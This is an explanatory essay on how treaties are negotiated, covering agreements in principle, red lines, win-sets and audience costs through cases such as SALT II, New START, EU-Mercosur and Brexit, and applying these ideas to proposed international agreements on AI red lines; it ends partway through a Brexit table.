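# How treaties are negotiated: from agreement in principle to the discovery of red lines, and what this means for agreements on advanced AI

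## What a negotiation has to settle, and the terms used for it

A treaty is a written agreement between states that binds them under international law. According to the United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide*, a document titled a convention, charter, protocol or even declaration can be a treaty, provided the states meant it to create legal rights and duties.

Treaty negotiation is how governments turn a common concern into a treaty. They have to settle what the treaty is for, who joins it, what each party must do and how the others can check. Each government must also decide whether the result is better than no treaty, usually without knowing what the others would settle for. Few governments arrive with all of this worked out. Many talks begin with an agreement in principle, meaning a declared shared aim or a rough outline of a deal, and governments negotiate the detailed obligations later.

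### From first contacts to entry into force

Before formal talks begin, officials sound one another out about whether a deal is worth attempting, what it might cover and who has to take part. Touval (1989), in *Multilateral Negotiation*, calls this phase pre-negotiation and notes that it may take years on highly technical subjects, such as the law of the sea. Deciding who takes part can be difficult. Before the 1954 Geneva Conference on Indochina, the United States did not recognise the People's Republic of China, yet it knew that no effective agreement was possible without Chinese participation.

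Each government then gives its negotiators a mandate, meaning instructions on what to seek and what they may concede. The European Union does this publicly for its trade talks. The Council, where the member governments sit, authorises the talks and issues "negotiating directives". The European Commission negotiates and consults the Council as it goes, according to the Council of the European Union's *EU trade negotiations*.

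Talks proceed in rounds, scheduled sessions between which delegations report home and receive new instructions. Wording still in dispute stays in square brackets in the draft. The number of rounds varies widely. The European Commission's *Overview of Ongoing Trade and Investment Negotiations*, from mid-2026, lists an investment agreement with Ecuador that took two rounds and about three months from mandate to conclusion. Talks with Australia, which had a mandate in May 2018, went through fifteen rounds, the last in April 2023, but the two sides did not announce a deal until 24 March 2026. A mandate limits what a round can achieve. Thai officials came to a round in February 2026 ready to discuss some politically sensitive points, but only those that needed no new political approval.

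Once the negotiators have a text, they adopt it, which fixes its form and content. At a conference convened to make a treaty, adoption takes two thirds of the states present and voting, unless the same majority chooses another rule. The representatives then authenticate the text, usually by signing or initialling it, and after that no state can change it alone. In trade agreements, lawyers also check the wording, a stage officials call legal scrubbing. This can be slow. The EU and Tajikistan finished negotiating in December 2024 and initialled their agreement in July 2025, and the lawyers were still working on it a year later.

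If a treaty requires ratification, a state that signs it does not consent to be bound until it ratifies. Signing shows that the state intends to continue and obliges it not to defeat the treaty's object and purpose in the meantime. Between signing and ratifying, the government has time to win approval at home and pass any laws it needs. A deal that satisfied every negotiator can fail at this stage because it lies outside a government's "win-set", the political scientist Robert Putnam's term for the deals that its legislature and public would accept.

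Entry into force is the last step, and it can come long after the text is finished. Most treaties specify a date or a number of ratifications. If a treaty specifies neither, the presumption is that all the negotiating states must consent first. The electronic commerce agreement negotiated by members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) needs 45 acceptances. Its convenors published a stable text in July 2024, but the WTO's members could not reach consensus on adding it to the organisation's rules, and 67 of them have since chosen to go ahead with interim arrangements.

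### A formula first, or concessions towards a midpoint

That sequence covers the legal steps, but not how people who want different things come to agree. There are two well-known accounts of that.

In *The Practical Negotiator* (1982), I. William Zartman and Maureen Berman divide a negotiation into diagnosis, formula and details. During diagnosis, the parties work out what the problem is and whether a joint solution would serve them better than acting alone. They then look for a formula, a general rule or exchange that both accept as the basis for the rest. *Processes for Impasse Resolution* (Wagner, 1991) gives the example of the Camp David talks, where the formula was that Egypt would offer full peace and Israel would return the territory it had occupied in the 1967 war. In the details stage, the parties apply the formula to each point.

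In the rival picture, each side opens with a demand well beyond what it expects to get, and the two give ground until they meet, without a formula. Economists built much of this theory. Frederik Zeuthen argued in 1930 that the next concession comes from whichever side is less willing to risk a breakdown, and that the two settle at the point where they are equally willing to risk one. Wagner illustrates the process with a teaching case by Howard Raiffa, in which a developer wants to buy the building of a halfway house that needs about $220,000 to move elsewhere. The developer offers $150,000 and the house asks for $600,000. The developer raises the offer to $250,000, the house comes down to $475,000, and the developer then makes a "final" offer of $300,000. The house asks for another $25,000 as a donation, which lets the developer pay more without visibly abandoning the final offer.

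Zartman reviewed case studies in 1978 and concluded that most negotiations settle a formula first and then the details. His conclusion deserves some caution because he helped develop this model, but there is good reason to expect the same order in treaties. Two bidders can move towards each other on a single price, but a treaty covers dozens of subjects, and it is hard to say what a midpoint would be until the parties have agreed what they are exchanging for what. Most concession theories also assume that each side knows the other's preferences perfectly, which governments do not. The two models are still less opposed than they seem because, as Wagner points out, bargaining over details involves much the same offers and counter-offers, with the end point already set.

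In real talks, the stages overlap. Touval notes that parties often agree on a formula before the formal talks open, and that demands which failed earlier tend to return at the end, when withholding consent gives a state the most leverage. Romania, Malta and Turkey did this at the 1975 Conference on Security and Cooperation in Europe, holding up its close until the others accepted their proposals. *Stages, Turning Points, and Crises* (Druckman 2017), a study of talks between Spain and the United States on military bases, treats turning points and crises as what moves a negotiation from one stage to the next. Stages also overlap in the EU's trade talks. The EU opened negotiations with the United Arab Emirates on 28 May 2025, about three weeks before the Council replaced a mandate dating from 1989. It closed its talks with India "at political level" in January 2026 while officials were still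 working on the market access schedules, which are a large part of the substance of a trade agreement.

### Limits, and the room between them

By either route, the parties can agree only on a deal that each prefers to no deal. Suppose two countries are negotiating a trade agreement, and the only open point is how many tonnes of beef a year the exporter may sell to the importer at a low tariff. The exporter's government needs a quota of at least 30,000 tonnes, and the importer's government can accept at most 45,000.

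Each government has a red line, a term that a party says, or has privately decided, it will not accept. For the exporter it is any quota below 30,000 tonnes, and for the importer any quota above 45,000. Since the quota is the only term still open, these figures also give each side's reservation value, the worst overall deal that it would still prefer to no deal. Both governments would accept any quota from 30,000 to 45,000 tonnes, a range called the zone of possible agreement. If the exporter's minimum were 50,000 tonnes, above the importer's maximum, the zone would be empty, and skill and goodwill could not produce a quota that both governments would sign.

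A reservation value depends on what a party would have if it walked away. For the halfway house it was $220,000, because a lower price would not have paid for the move. Events outside the negotiation can therefore change a party's reservation value. If the beef exporter loses another large customer during the talks, it may accept a quota it would have refused earlier.

So far the limit on beef has also been the limit on the whole deal, but in a real treaty the two usually differ. Suppose the exporter insists on 50,000 tonnes only because, with the rest of the agreement as it stands, a smaller quota would make the deal not worth having. Suppose also that each 1,000 tonnes is worth $1 million a year to the exporter and costs the importer the same. The importer then offers to cut its tariff on wine, which is worth $12 million to the exporter and costs the importer $4 million. The exporter can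 now accept as little as 38,000 tonnes, and the importer, after the cost of the wine concession, can go no higher than 41,000. The zone has reopened between those two figures because the wine concession is worth more to the exporter than it costs the importer. Negotiators use the term "side payment" for a benefit given on one matter to obtain consent on another.

If, on the other hand, the exporter's parliament will vote down any agreement with less than 50,000 tonnes of beef in it, whatever else the agreement contains, concessions on wine won't help. Concessions elsewhere in the deal can make up for a shortfall in the package's overall value, but not for crossing a limit that holds on one issue regardless of the rest. The other side will find it hard to tell a minimum for the whole package from a limit on one issue, because a delegation will describe either as a red line.

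The EU's talks with South Korea on postal and courier services may illustrate a limit on a single issue. Korea will accept only a non-binding obligation on practices that distort the market, and the European Commission calls that "a red line for the EU". The Commission has proposed several compromises, but Korea has accepted none of them.

Australia's position on beef was close to the invented example. The Express Tribune (2026) reported that beef was one of the biggest disagreements behind the collapse of the EU's talks with Australia in 2023. An industry statement on the website of Meat & Livestock Australia, the producers' marketing and research body, put the minimum at 50,000 tonnes, the amount needed to match what the EU had given Australia's competitors. The 2026 agreement contains 30,600 tonnes of new access, or 35,000 tonnes in total according to Australia's trade ministry, DFAT.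 So 50,000 tonnes was not the government's limit by 2026, though it may have been the farmers'.

Experts who spoke to the German broadcaster DW attributed the change since 2023 to a far more combative climate in world trade more than to the fine print. In the terms used here, having no deal had become worse, so a poorer deal became acceptable. Issues other than beef may also have mattered. The European Commission's *EU-Australia trade deal in a nutshell* lists better EU access to critical raw materials, along with a separate security and defence partnership. We can't tell from the outcome alone how much each factor counted, or whether Australia would have accepted 30,600 tonnes three years earlier.

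### The other meaning of "red line"

In discussions of AI, "red lines" can also mean specific prohibitions on uses or behaviours of AI that are too dangerous to permit under any circumstances. This is the definition used by the organisers of the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which was launched on 22 September 2025, during the UN General Assembly, by three research and advocacy groups, the French Center for AI Safety, The Future Society and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. Its signatories, more than 200 prominent people at the launch and over 300 since, ask governments to reach an international agreement on AI red lines by the end of 2026. The organisers' examples include a ban on giving an AI system the authority to launch nuclear weapons, and a ban on systems copying or significantly improving themselves without explicit human authorisation.

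An AI red line is a rule that a treaty might contain, while a negotiating red line is a term that a government will not sign. The refused term may well be an AI red line, or the inspections needed to enforce one. Both senses came up at the UN in September 2026. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, called for agreed international red lines on AI, in the sense of prohibitions, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*. About two weeks later, President Trump told the General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control the technology, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). This was a negotiating red line, though a speech cannot show how firm it is or exactly which agreements it rules out. Below, "red line" on its own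 means the negotiating kind.

The organisers of the Global Call argue that such prohibitions are feasible because they are the least that rival states can agree on. In bargaining terms, they expect a zone of possible agreement to exist, but they have not tried to locate it. They leave the choice and definition of particular lines to later "scientific-diplomatic dialogues". Under their timetable, which is more modest than the headline demand, 2026 would end with either a General Assembly resolution inviting negotiations or a ministerial statement launching them.

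Governments have been about as general. On 21 September 2026 the leaders of Finland and Norway launched a statement on frontier AI, the most advanced systems, backed by 22 political leaders. They asked UN members to explore an institution that would bring governments together when AI systems cross defined thresholds of capability. The statement specifies no thresholds, and in *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, Hindustan Times did not find the United States, China, Britain or France among the signatories. Two months later the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, urged member states to develop a framework within a year for managing AI risks, as reported in Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Some campaigners go further and hold that talks on a binding treaty could open now, without a draft text. Whether they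 are right depends on how far talks can go on a shared aim alone.

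## How an agreement in principle is reached and what it fixes

An agreement in principle usually contains more than a shared aim. In Moscow on 6 July 2009, US President Barack Obama and Russian President Dmitry Medvedev signed a two-page outline of a treaty to replace START, the 1991 agreement that limited their countries' long-range nuclear weapons. The *Joint Understanding by President Barack H. Obama and President Dmitry A. Medvedev* (2009) announces the aim of further cuts, gives a range of numbers for each of the two main limits and lists ten elements for the new treaty. Some of these elements settled real questions, such as how long the treaty would last (ten years) and whether each country could choose its own mix of missiles, submarines and bombers (it could). Others were little more than headings, such as the entry on how to count the weapons, which reads in full, "Provisions for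 calculating these limits."

Trade outlines tend to be longer. The EU reached one on 28 June 2019 with Mercosur, the South American bloc whose members in these talks were Argentina, Brazil, Paraguay and Uruguay. The summary in the European Commission's *New EU-Mercosur trade agreement* (2019) covers seventeen subjects, from tariffs to dispute settlement, and states that it "is not a legal text". Some of the numbers were already exact. Within a week Ireland's agriculture minister, who had not yet seen the full texts, listed them in a written answer to parliament (Oireachtas, 2019). Mercosur could sell the EU 99,000 tonnes of beef a year at a 7.5% duty and 180,000 tonnes of poultry duty-free.

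Officials do most of the work on an outline, and leaders often settle the last few points at a summit, whose date serves as a deadline. President Gerald Ford and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev did this at Vladivostok in November 1974, during the talks on SALT II, a treaty to cap both countries' long-range nuclear forces. Ford recalls in his memoir, in a passage reproduced by the Ford Library, that two points were still open on the eve of the meeting. One was how many launchers each side could have, and how many missiles with MIRVs (several warheads that can each hit a different target). The other was whether the two countries should have equal numbers, or the Soviet Union more launchers and the United States more MIRVs. The defence secretary and the military chiefs wanted equal numbers but doubted that Moscow would agree. Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state, advised Ford to hold out,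 and Brezhnev accepted equal ceilings.

An outline leaves out most of what lawyers and inspectors will later need, such as definitions, counting rules, inspection procedures and product-by-product tariff schedules. Negotiators often omit these details for lack of time, but sometimes they leave a point out because they have already discussed it and disagree.

### Wording that both sides can sign

The Moscow outline was deliberately vague in at least one place. A US diplomatic cable that WikiLeaks (2009) published describes a meeting in Geneva two weeks before the summit, where the Russian delegation proposed changes to an American draft. Russia wanted limits of 500 delivery vehicles (the missiles and bombers that carry the warheads) and 1,675 warheads. It also wanted to delete the American counting rules and say only that the treaty would contain counting rules. The text the presidents signed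 had no counting rules and gave ranges of 500 to 1,100 delivery vehicles and 1,500 to 1,675 warheads. One end of each range was the Russian figure, and the other was presumably the American one. The range for delivery vehicles mostly recorded how far apart the two sides were, although Medvedev told reporters that the agreed levels made this "a very concrete subject" (Garamone, 2009, *Obama, Medvedev agree to reduce nuclear stockpiles*).

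Russia wanted the treaty to constrain American missile defences, and the United States did not. The outline left this dispute open too, promising "a provision on the interrelationship of strategic offensive and strategic defensive arms" without indicating what the provision would do. It also called for a provision on basing "strategic offensive arms" only on each party's own territory. According to Podvig (2009), in *Good progress at the Moscow summit*, Russia had hoped to use that provision against missile defences stationed abroad, but the word "offensive" ruled this out.

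Two governments may sign a vague text when no explicit one would suit both. Suppose government A wants a treaty to restrict missile defence and government B does not. Compared with no deal, each government values the treaty at 4 if its own position prevails and at −2 if the other's does. Either explicit text would leave one government worse off than no deal, so they can sign neither. If they sign an outline that postpones the question, and both outcomes are equally likely, its expected value to each government is half of 4 minus half of 2, which is 1, so both have a reason to sign. If each government thinks its own chance of prevailing is 60%, the expected value rises to 1.6.

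The disagreement comes back when the drafters have to choose. One government then faces a loss of 2 again and can refuse the treaty, unless the other offers it something elsewhere in the package. This may partly explain Touval's observation that parties often have second thoughts when they put tentative understandings into legal language. Postponing the question still has some value, because the governments may find a suitable trade in the meantime. But a vague outline can also hide the fact that no deal would be acceptable to both.

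### Three outlines and the treaties that followed

| Talks | Outline | Final text | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALT II | November 1974: 2,400 launchers and heavy bombers each, of which 1,320 could have MIRVs | June 1979: 2,400, falling to 2,250 in 1981; the 1,320 now also covers bombers with long-range cruise missiles | About four and a half years |
| New START | July 2009: 500–1,100 delivery vehicles and 1,500–1,675 warheads each | April 2010: 700 deployed delivery vehicles, 800 launchers and bombers including those not deployed, and 1,550 warheads | Nine months |
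| EU-Mercosur | June 2019: 99,000 tonnes of beef at 7.5%; tariffs to go on 91% of trade on Mercosur's side and 92% on the EU's | January 2026: the same beef quota and percentages, with new terms on climate, forests and industry | About six and a half years |

The public statement from Vladivostok refers only to "a certain agreed aggregate number" of delivery vehicles (White House, 1974). The two sides recorded the figures themselves in a separate note, whose terms appear in Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)*, along with a ban on building new land-based launchers for intercontinental missiles. The leaders expected their negotiators to finish in 1975. Ford was confident of signing "as soon as technicians had ironed out the few remaining problems", according to the Gerald R. Ford Foundation's *Salt II Discussions with USSR*.

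The remaining problems turned out to be political and concerned which weapons the ceilings covered. The limit of 2,400 included heavy bombers, but the two sides had not agreed which aircraft counted as such. American negotiators wanted to include the Backfire, a new Soviet bomber that might reach the United States on some flight paths, while the Soviet side insisted it was a medium-range aircraft. The note also counted bomber-carried missiles with a range above 600 kilometres. Soviet negotiators took "missiles" to include cruise missiles, which fly like small pilotless aircraft and in which the United States had a lead. The Americans replied that the word meant only ballistic missiles.

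In March 1977 Ford's successor, Jimmy Carter, proposed cuts well below the Vladivostok ceilings. Brezhnev refused, and the talks went back to the 1974 numbers. The treaty that Carter and Brezhnev signed in Vienna on 18 June 1979 left the two disputes mostly to side arrangements. Bombers carrying long-range cruise missiles counted towards the 1,320 limit. A protocol that would expire at the end of 1981 barred the deployment of long-range cruise missiles on land and at sea. The treaty did not cover the Backfire, but the Soviet Union separately gave an assurance that it would not raise production above 30 a year. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, Carter asked the Senate to postpone its vote, and the treaty never entered into force. The Vladivostok ceilings had nonetheless survived more than four years of argument and a change of president almost intact.

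The 2009 outline seemed less promising, because the two sides had not agreed on one of its two main numbers. Under START's counting rules, the United States had 1,198 delivery vehicles in January 2009 and Russia had 814, according to *START follow-on* (2009), an analysis by the nuclear policy think tank BASIC. A limit of 500 would have made the United States give up more than half of its total, while a limit of 1,100 would have required no cuts from Russia. Podvig doubted that there was much room for compromise. A reader of the post suggested getting around the problem by changing the rules for removing a weapon from the count. The American total included empty silos, mothballed bombers and submarines converted to conventional weapons, and these still counted because the United States had not destroyed them in the way START required.

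The negotiators compromised on which weapons would count toward the limits. New START, signed in Prague on 8 April 2010, has one limit for deployed delivery vehicles and a higher one that also covers non-deployed launchers and bombers. It also made converted weapons easier to remove from the count. The preamble acknowledges the link between offence and defence, but the articles restrict missile defence very little, which is roughly what Podvig had hoped for. START had expired in December 2009, so the negotiators missed their deadline by four months.

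New START probably went faster than SALT II because its drafters could work from an earlier treaty, START. Under the Joint Understanding, they were to take START's inspections, data exchanges and definitions and make them simpler and cheaper. The Vladivostok negotiators had only a 1972 interim agreement to work from, and it did not cover bombers, so they had no agreed definition of a heavy bomber.

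The EU and Mercosur, by contrast, had largely settled the terms, but people outside the talks then objected to the bargain. By late August 2019, two months after the announcement, fires in the Brazilian Amazon had turned EU policy-makers and environmental groups against the deal, and European farmers' associations were attacking it too, according to the European Parliament's *International Agreements in Progress* (2019). With both camps opposed, ratification looked impossible, according to the Irish Farmers Journal's *What changed in Mercosur deal between 2019 and 2024* (2024). In the terms used earlier, the outline lay outside the EU's win-set.

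The two sides reopened the text in March 2023 and announced a new conclusion on 6 December 2024. The EU obtained a commitment on deforestation and a clause that allows suspension of the agreement if a party leaves the Paris climate agreement. In return Mercosur, and Brazil above all, got more freedom to favour local firms in public purchasing and more time before tariffs on imported electric vehicles come down. The two sides left most of the 2019 exchange unchanged. The European Commission's *EU-Mercosur* (2024) lists the EU's tariff schedule with no mark of revision and Mercosur's with a new annex of changes. Dupré and Kpenou (2025), in *Key Insights into the Final EU-Mercosur Agreement*, a critical analysis from the Veblen Institute in France, quote a factsheet in which the Brazilian government confirms that the two sides did not reopen the meat quotas.

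One addition shows that vague wording can last into a final text. At Mercosur's request, the agreement lets a party seek compensation when the other side's new rules undercut the trade it was promised, even if those rules break no obligation. European officials say this mechanism does not apply to laws the EU had already adopted, such as its deforestation regulation, while Uruguay's government says it will let Mercosur offset the effects of the EU's environmental measures. Dupré and Kpenou point out that the agreement's definition of a "measure" includes laws not yet fully implemented when the talks ended, which favours the South American reading, but arbitrators may eventually have to decide.

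The EU and Mercosur signed two agreements on 17 January 2026. The wider partnership needs ratification by all 27 EU states, and an interim agreement covers trade until the partnership takes over. Four days after the signing, the European Parliament voted by 334 to 324 to ask the Court of Justice of the European Union whether the deal is compatible with the EU treaties. The interim agreement has applied provisionally since 1 May 2026, and on 29 September the court refused Poland's request to suspend it, according to the court's *The Vice-President of the Court of Justice dismisses Poland’s application to suspend* (2026). The court's opinion on the whole deal could take until early 2028, according to MercoPress's *EU-Mercosur deal, six months on* (2026), though the EU's trade commissioner expects a ruling in 2027.

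Bargaining has continued since the agreement took effect. In December, la diaria's *Uruguay pidió “voluntad política” y “sentido de equilibrio”* (2026) reported that the Mercosur countries had not agreed how to divide the EU's quotas among themselves. Paraguay wants a quarter for each country, Uruguay and Argentina want shares based on past trade with the EU, and Brazil prefers shares based on each country's trade with the whole world. Brazil currently cannot use its beef access however the quotas are divided. Since 3 September the EU has refused Brazilian meat, poultry, eggs and honey because of its rules on antibiotics in livestock, according to the Khaleej Times commentary *Europe signed the Mercosur deal* (2026). The Brazilian government calls this protectionism.

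### What an outline obliges its signatories to do

A government can abandon an agreement in principle more easily than a signed treaty. Under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the 1969 convention on how states make and apply treaties, a state that has signed a treaty must not defeat the treaty's object and purpose before ratification, unless it has made clear that it will not join. A joint statement about a treaty that nobody has yet written does not create this duty. If the Soviet Union or the United States had exceeded the Vladivostok ceilings in 1975, it would have broken a political promise and probably wrecked the talks, but it would not have breached this rule.

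States can, however, bind themselves to negotiate. Lawyers distinguish a duty to negotiate, which a state meets by taking part in good faith, from a duty to conclude, which it meets only by reaching an agreement. The best-known example is Article VI of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, under which each party undertakes "to pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the nuclear arms race and on nuclear disarmament. These words describe only a duty to negotiate, but in a 1996 advisory opinion the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, held that states must also bring the disarmament talks to a conclusion. Advisory opinions are not binding, and when the Marshall Islands sued Britain under Article VI, the court dismissed the case in 2016 without deciding what the article requires.

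The International Court of Justice took a narrower view of looser promises in *Obligation to Negotiate Access* (2018), a case that Bolivia brought against Chile. Bolivia, which had lost its coast to Chile in a nineteenth-century war, argued that a long series of Chilean agreements, declarations and other statements had created a duty to negotiate sovereign access to the Pacific. According to a note by the law firm Fietta, Bolivia's lawyers also invoked legitimate expectations and estoppel, the principle that a state may not go back on a position others have relied on.

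Twelve of the fifteen judges found that Chile had no such duty, as Diplomat Magazine's *Historic decision of the International Court of Justice, no obligation to negotiate* (2018) reported. They accepted that states can commit themselves to negotiate if their words show that they meant to be bound, but held that this duty does not require them to reach agreement. Daudet (2018), in *Dissenting Opinion of Judge ad hoc Daudet*, accused the majority of "excessive formalism" and thought that the statements together might have had a legal effect that none had alone. If that view had prevailed, governments would have had more reason to fear signing hopeful joint statements. As the law stands, they can sign them at little legal risk, and whether an outline leads to a treaty depends mostly on what is in it.

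### Whether the main exchange is settled

The papers Bolivia submitted to the court include an example of an outline without terms. In 2006 Bolivia and Chile drew up a 13-point agenda for their relations, and point 6 was "the maritime issue". It named the subject but not what Bolivia might receive or what Chile might want in return. In the 1970s the two governments had discussed a specific exchange, in which Chile would give Bolivia a corridor to the sea for an equal area of Bolivian land. Bolivia came to reject the swap, and Peru, which had a treaty right to be consulted, proposed other terms. The talks collapsed in 1978. Leaving the exchange off the 2006 agenda let both governments keep talking without facing that disagreement again.

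At Vladivostok, by contrast, each side could see what it was giving up. The Soviet Union accepted equal ceilings and stopped asking the United States to count its nuclear-capable aircraft in Europe, and the United States accepted ceilings high enough to leave most Soviet missiles in place. The EU and Mercosur had traded access for farm goods against access for industrial goods, and had set quantities for the most sensitive goods. In both cases the central terms survived later disputes that could have ended a vaguer deal. The 2009 outline was less complete, since the delivery-vehicle limit was still open. But the presidents had settled that the limits would be equal, that each side could choose its own forces and that inspections would continue, so the negotiators still had to agree on the number and the rules for counting towards it.

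Even after governments settle the main exchange, a treaty may take a long time to finish and may never be ratified, as happened with SALT II. Governments that want a framework convention, with specific obligations to follow later, can begin with less than this. Others begin with more, as the United States did at the Washington Naval Conference of 1921, where it opened with exact numbers of ships. But where governments want binding limits on one another, as some do for advanced AI, it is useful to check any joint statement, including the understandings between the United States and China in 2026, for what each side has agreed to give up.

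How much the outline itself contributes is less clear. Governments that are already close to a deal find it easy to write the exchange down, so a specific outline may be more a sign of progress than a cause of it. The table also includes only talks that ended in a signed text. Still, drafting an outline can draw out information that general discussion would not. In Geneva in June 2009, an argument over a short summit statement led Russia to give figures for both of the main limits, nine months before the treaty was ready to sign.

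## Where red lines come from and how firm they are

Many red lines come from groups at home that take no part in the talks but can make a deal politically damaging or impossible for their government. Australia's beef producers, for example, asked for access to the EU for at least 50,000 tonnes, and their government signed for 30,600. *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (Putnam, 1988) treats a negotiation as a "two-level game", in which a leader bargains with foreign governments and with groups at home, and needs both to accept the same text.

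### Bargaining on two levels

Putnam's model splits the process into two stages. At Level I, the negotiators reach a tentative agreement. At Level II, each negotiator's constituents decide whether to accept it. Putnam calls this decision ratification even when nobody votes. If a debtor government promises the International Monetary Fund (IMF) that it will cut spending and trade unions refuse to cooperate, ratification has in effect failed. Ratification does not require a democracy either. In 1930, the Japanese military had a say in whether Japan would accept the London Naval Treaty.

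The constituents can only accept or reject the agreement, because any change they make reopens the talks with the other country. They therefore compare it with no deal, even if they can imagine a better one. The agreements they would accept form the country's win-set. A deal must lie in both countries' win-sets, and the larger these are, the more likely they are to overlap. Before the Falklands war of 1982, British and Argentine negotiators reached several tentative agreements, but one government or the other rejected each of them for domestic reasons.

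In practice the stages overlap. Governments sound out ministries, parties and industries before talks open, and negotiators drop ideas they expect to fail at home. A red line may therefore reflect a prediction of how a vote would go, when that vote never takes place and the prediction can be wrong.

Ratification also creates a second way for a promise to fail. In voluntary defection, a government chooses to break its word because it benefits from doing so. In involuntary defection, the government means to keep its word but cannot get approval at home. During the Kennedy Round of trade talks in the 1960s, American negotiators agreed to abolish the "American Selling Price", a customs rule that raised the duty on certain imports, but Congress refused to go along. Inspections and penalties can discourage a government from cheating, but they don't help a leader who lacks the votes. The other side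 may also struggle to tell which kind of defection it faces, since a government that has changed its mind can blame its legislature.

### What makes a win-set large or small

Putnam names three things that determine the size of a win-set. One is the preferences of people at home and the coalitions they can form. The less these people would lose without a deal, the fewer deals they will accept, so a large, self-sufficient country can be expected to make fewer agreements and drive harder bargains than a small one that depends on trade.

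The kind of disagreement at home also affects how much room a negotiator has. On some subjects, people all want the same thing and differ only over how much to risk for it. Few Americans, for example, were likely to complain that an arms treaty cut Soviet forces too deeply. On other subjects, some people think a deal goes too far and others think it doesn't go far enough, which can make a divided country easier to make a deal with than a united one. Suppose a deal could take form A or form B, and 45% of voters would accept only A, 45% would accept only B, and 10% would accept either. Each form then wins 55% against no deal, so both are in the win-set. If instead 90% would accept only A and 10% would accept either, only A can pass.

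Political institutions are the second determinant of the win-set's size. The United States Senate must approve a treaty by a two-thirds vote, so 34 of its 100 members can block one that the other 66 support. Strict party discipline makes the win-set larger, because the leader can count on more votes. Procedural rules can also change its size. After the American Selling Price affair, Congress passed a trade act in 1974 that guaranteed a yes-or-no vote on trade agreements, partly to reassure foreign governments that it would not rewrite what they had negotiated.

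The third determinant is what the negotiators themselves do. Jimmy Carter's White House offered public works projects to wavering senators to get the Panama Canal treaties ratified. A small concession to an undecided legislator can win more votes than a large one to a firm supporter. A negotiator can also try to widen the other country's win-set. In 1977, after Italian unions and left-wing parties opposed the IMF's demands for austerity, the IMF's negotiator consulted them directly and recast the proposal around long-term investment, while keeping the short-term demands.

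### Using a narrow win-set as leverage

A large win-set at home makes agreement easier, but if the other side knows how much a negotiator could accept, it will ask for more. The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out in 1960 that a negotiator who plainly cannot make concessions may get a better deal than one who can.

In the beef talks invented earlier, both governments would accept any quota from 30,000 to 45,000 tonnes. Suppose the importer's parliament raises the vote needed to approve trade agreements from half to two thirds, and the largest quota that can pass falls to 35,000 tonnes. The two governments can now agree only on a quota between 30,000 and 35,000, so the exporter has lost the outcomes it liked best. If the parliament goes further and requires near-unanimity, the largest quota that can pass may fall to 25,000. That is below the exporter's minimum, so there is no deal, and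 the importer loses the gains it was trying to increase.

The tactic works only if the other side sees the constraint and believes it. During the Panama Canal negotiations, the American secretary of state told the Panamanians several times that the treaty had to be acceptable to at least 67 senators. Carter wrote to Omar Torrijos, Panama's leader, that further American concessions would seriously threaten ratification. These statements were useful to the American side, but they could also have been true.

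A leader without a difficult senate can create a similar constraint by announcing a red line in public, so that abandoning it would be embarrassing. One danger is that the other side may be doing the same. If the importer's prime minister promises farmers that the quota will never exceed 35,000 tonnes, and the exporter's prime minister promises never to accept less than 40,000, they have ruled out deals that both would have preferred to no deal. The red line can also be hard to drop once it is no longer useful, because constituents who have heard for months that a demand is vital may reject the compromise the leader privately had in mind.

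### What leaders pay for backing down

A public commitment has force only if breaking it harms the leader. Political scientists use the term "audience cost" for the domestic harm to a leader who makes a threat and then backs down. Most of the evidence comes from survey experiments on military threats, in which researchers give randomly chosen groups different versions of a crisis and compare their opinions of the leader. Tomz (2007), in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, found audience costs under a wide range of conditions, and they were larger the further the leader had escalated before backing down.

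A leader who would lose support by backing down from a threat may still back down if voters would dislike the war more, and a foreign government that knows this can ignore the threat. *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining* (Trager 2011) therefore used two large experiments on representative samples to compare the political damage from backing down with the damage from going to war. The same comparison applies to a treaty. Voters may resent a broken promise on beef, but the leader has to weigh their resentment against how the same voters would react to losing the whole agreement.

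Leaders who back down can also limit how much support they lose. *Is There a Trump Effect?* reports an experiment, run during the 2016 presidential transition, in which the leader who backed down was Donald Trump, Barack Obama or just "The President". Republicans and Democrats punished Trump equally, despite the polarisation of the time. But both Trump and Obama lost less support when they justified the retreat as in America's interest, and even Democrats accepted this justification from Trump.

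In trade disputes, leaders may lose public support for making the threat itself. *Trade Rage* reports an experiment using scenarios in which the United States had a trade deficit with China, Canada or an unnamed country. The president either did nothing, threatened tariffs and backed down, or threatened tariffs and imposed them. Respondents rated the president lower for making the threat but generally supported backing down, apparently because they did not want to pay for the tariffs.

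These results suggest that a president who crosses a declared red line can usually explain it, at least to the general public. They are weaker evidence about organised groups, because a national sample contains few beef farmers, for example. Farmers, or a faction of the governing party, are the most likely to remember the promise and to have the votes to punish a president who breaks it. Critics of the theory also argue that leaders avoid empty threats mainly because such threats are bad policy, and that embarrassment over the inconsistency is a minor consideration.

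### Brexit and the staircase

The United Kingdom's negotiations to leave the EU show how a set of public red lines can limit the agreements available. Theresa May, the prime minister, had said that the country would leave the EU's single market and customs union and the jurisdiction of its Court of Justice. On 15 December 2017 Michel Barnier, the EU's chief negotiator, showed the leaders of the other 27 member states a slide of a staircase. Full membership was at the top, and each step down was a looser relationship that the EU already had with some other country. Barnier had written the British red lines beside the steps they ruled out.

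*Brexit* (2018), a set of slides on the Dutch Senate's website, reproduces the red lines at each step, and HuffPost's *Hard Brexit Explained In One 'Killer Graphic'* (2017) names the countries:

| Existing relationship | British red lines that ruled it out |
|---|---|
| Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein, in the European Economic Area | No jurisdiction for the EU court; no free movement of people; no substantial payments; freedom to set its own regulations |
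| Switzerland | No free movement; no substantial payments; freedom to set its own regulations |
| Ukraine, with an association agreement | No jurisdiction for the EU court; freedom to set its own regulations |
| Turkey, in a form of customs union | An independent trade policy |
| South Korea and Canada, with free trade agreements | None |

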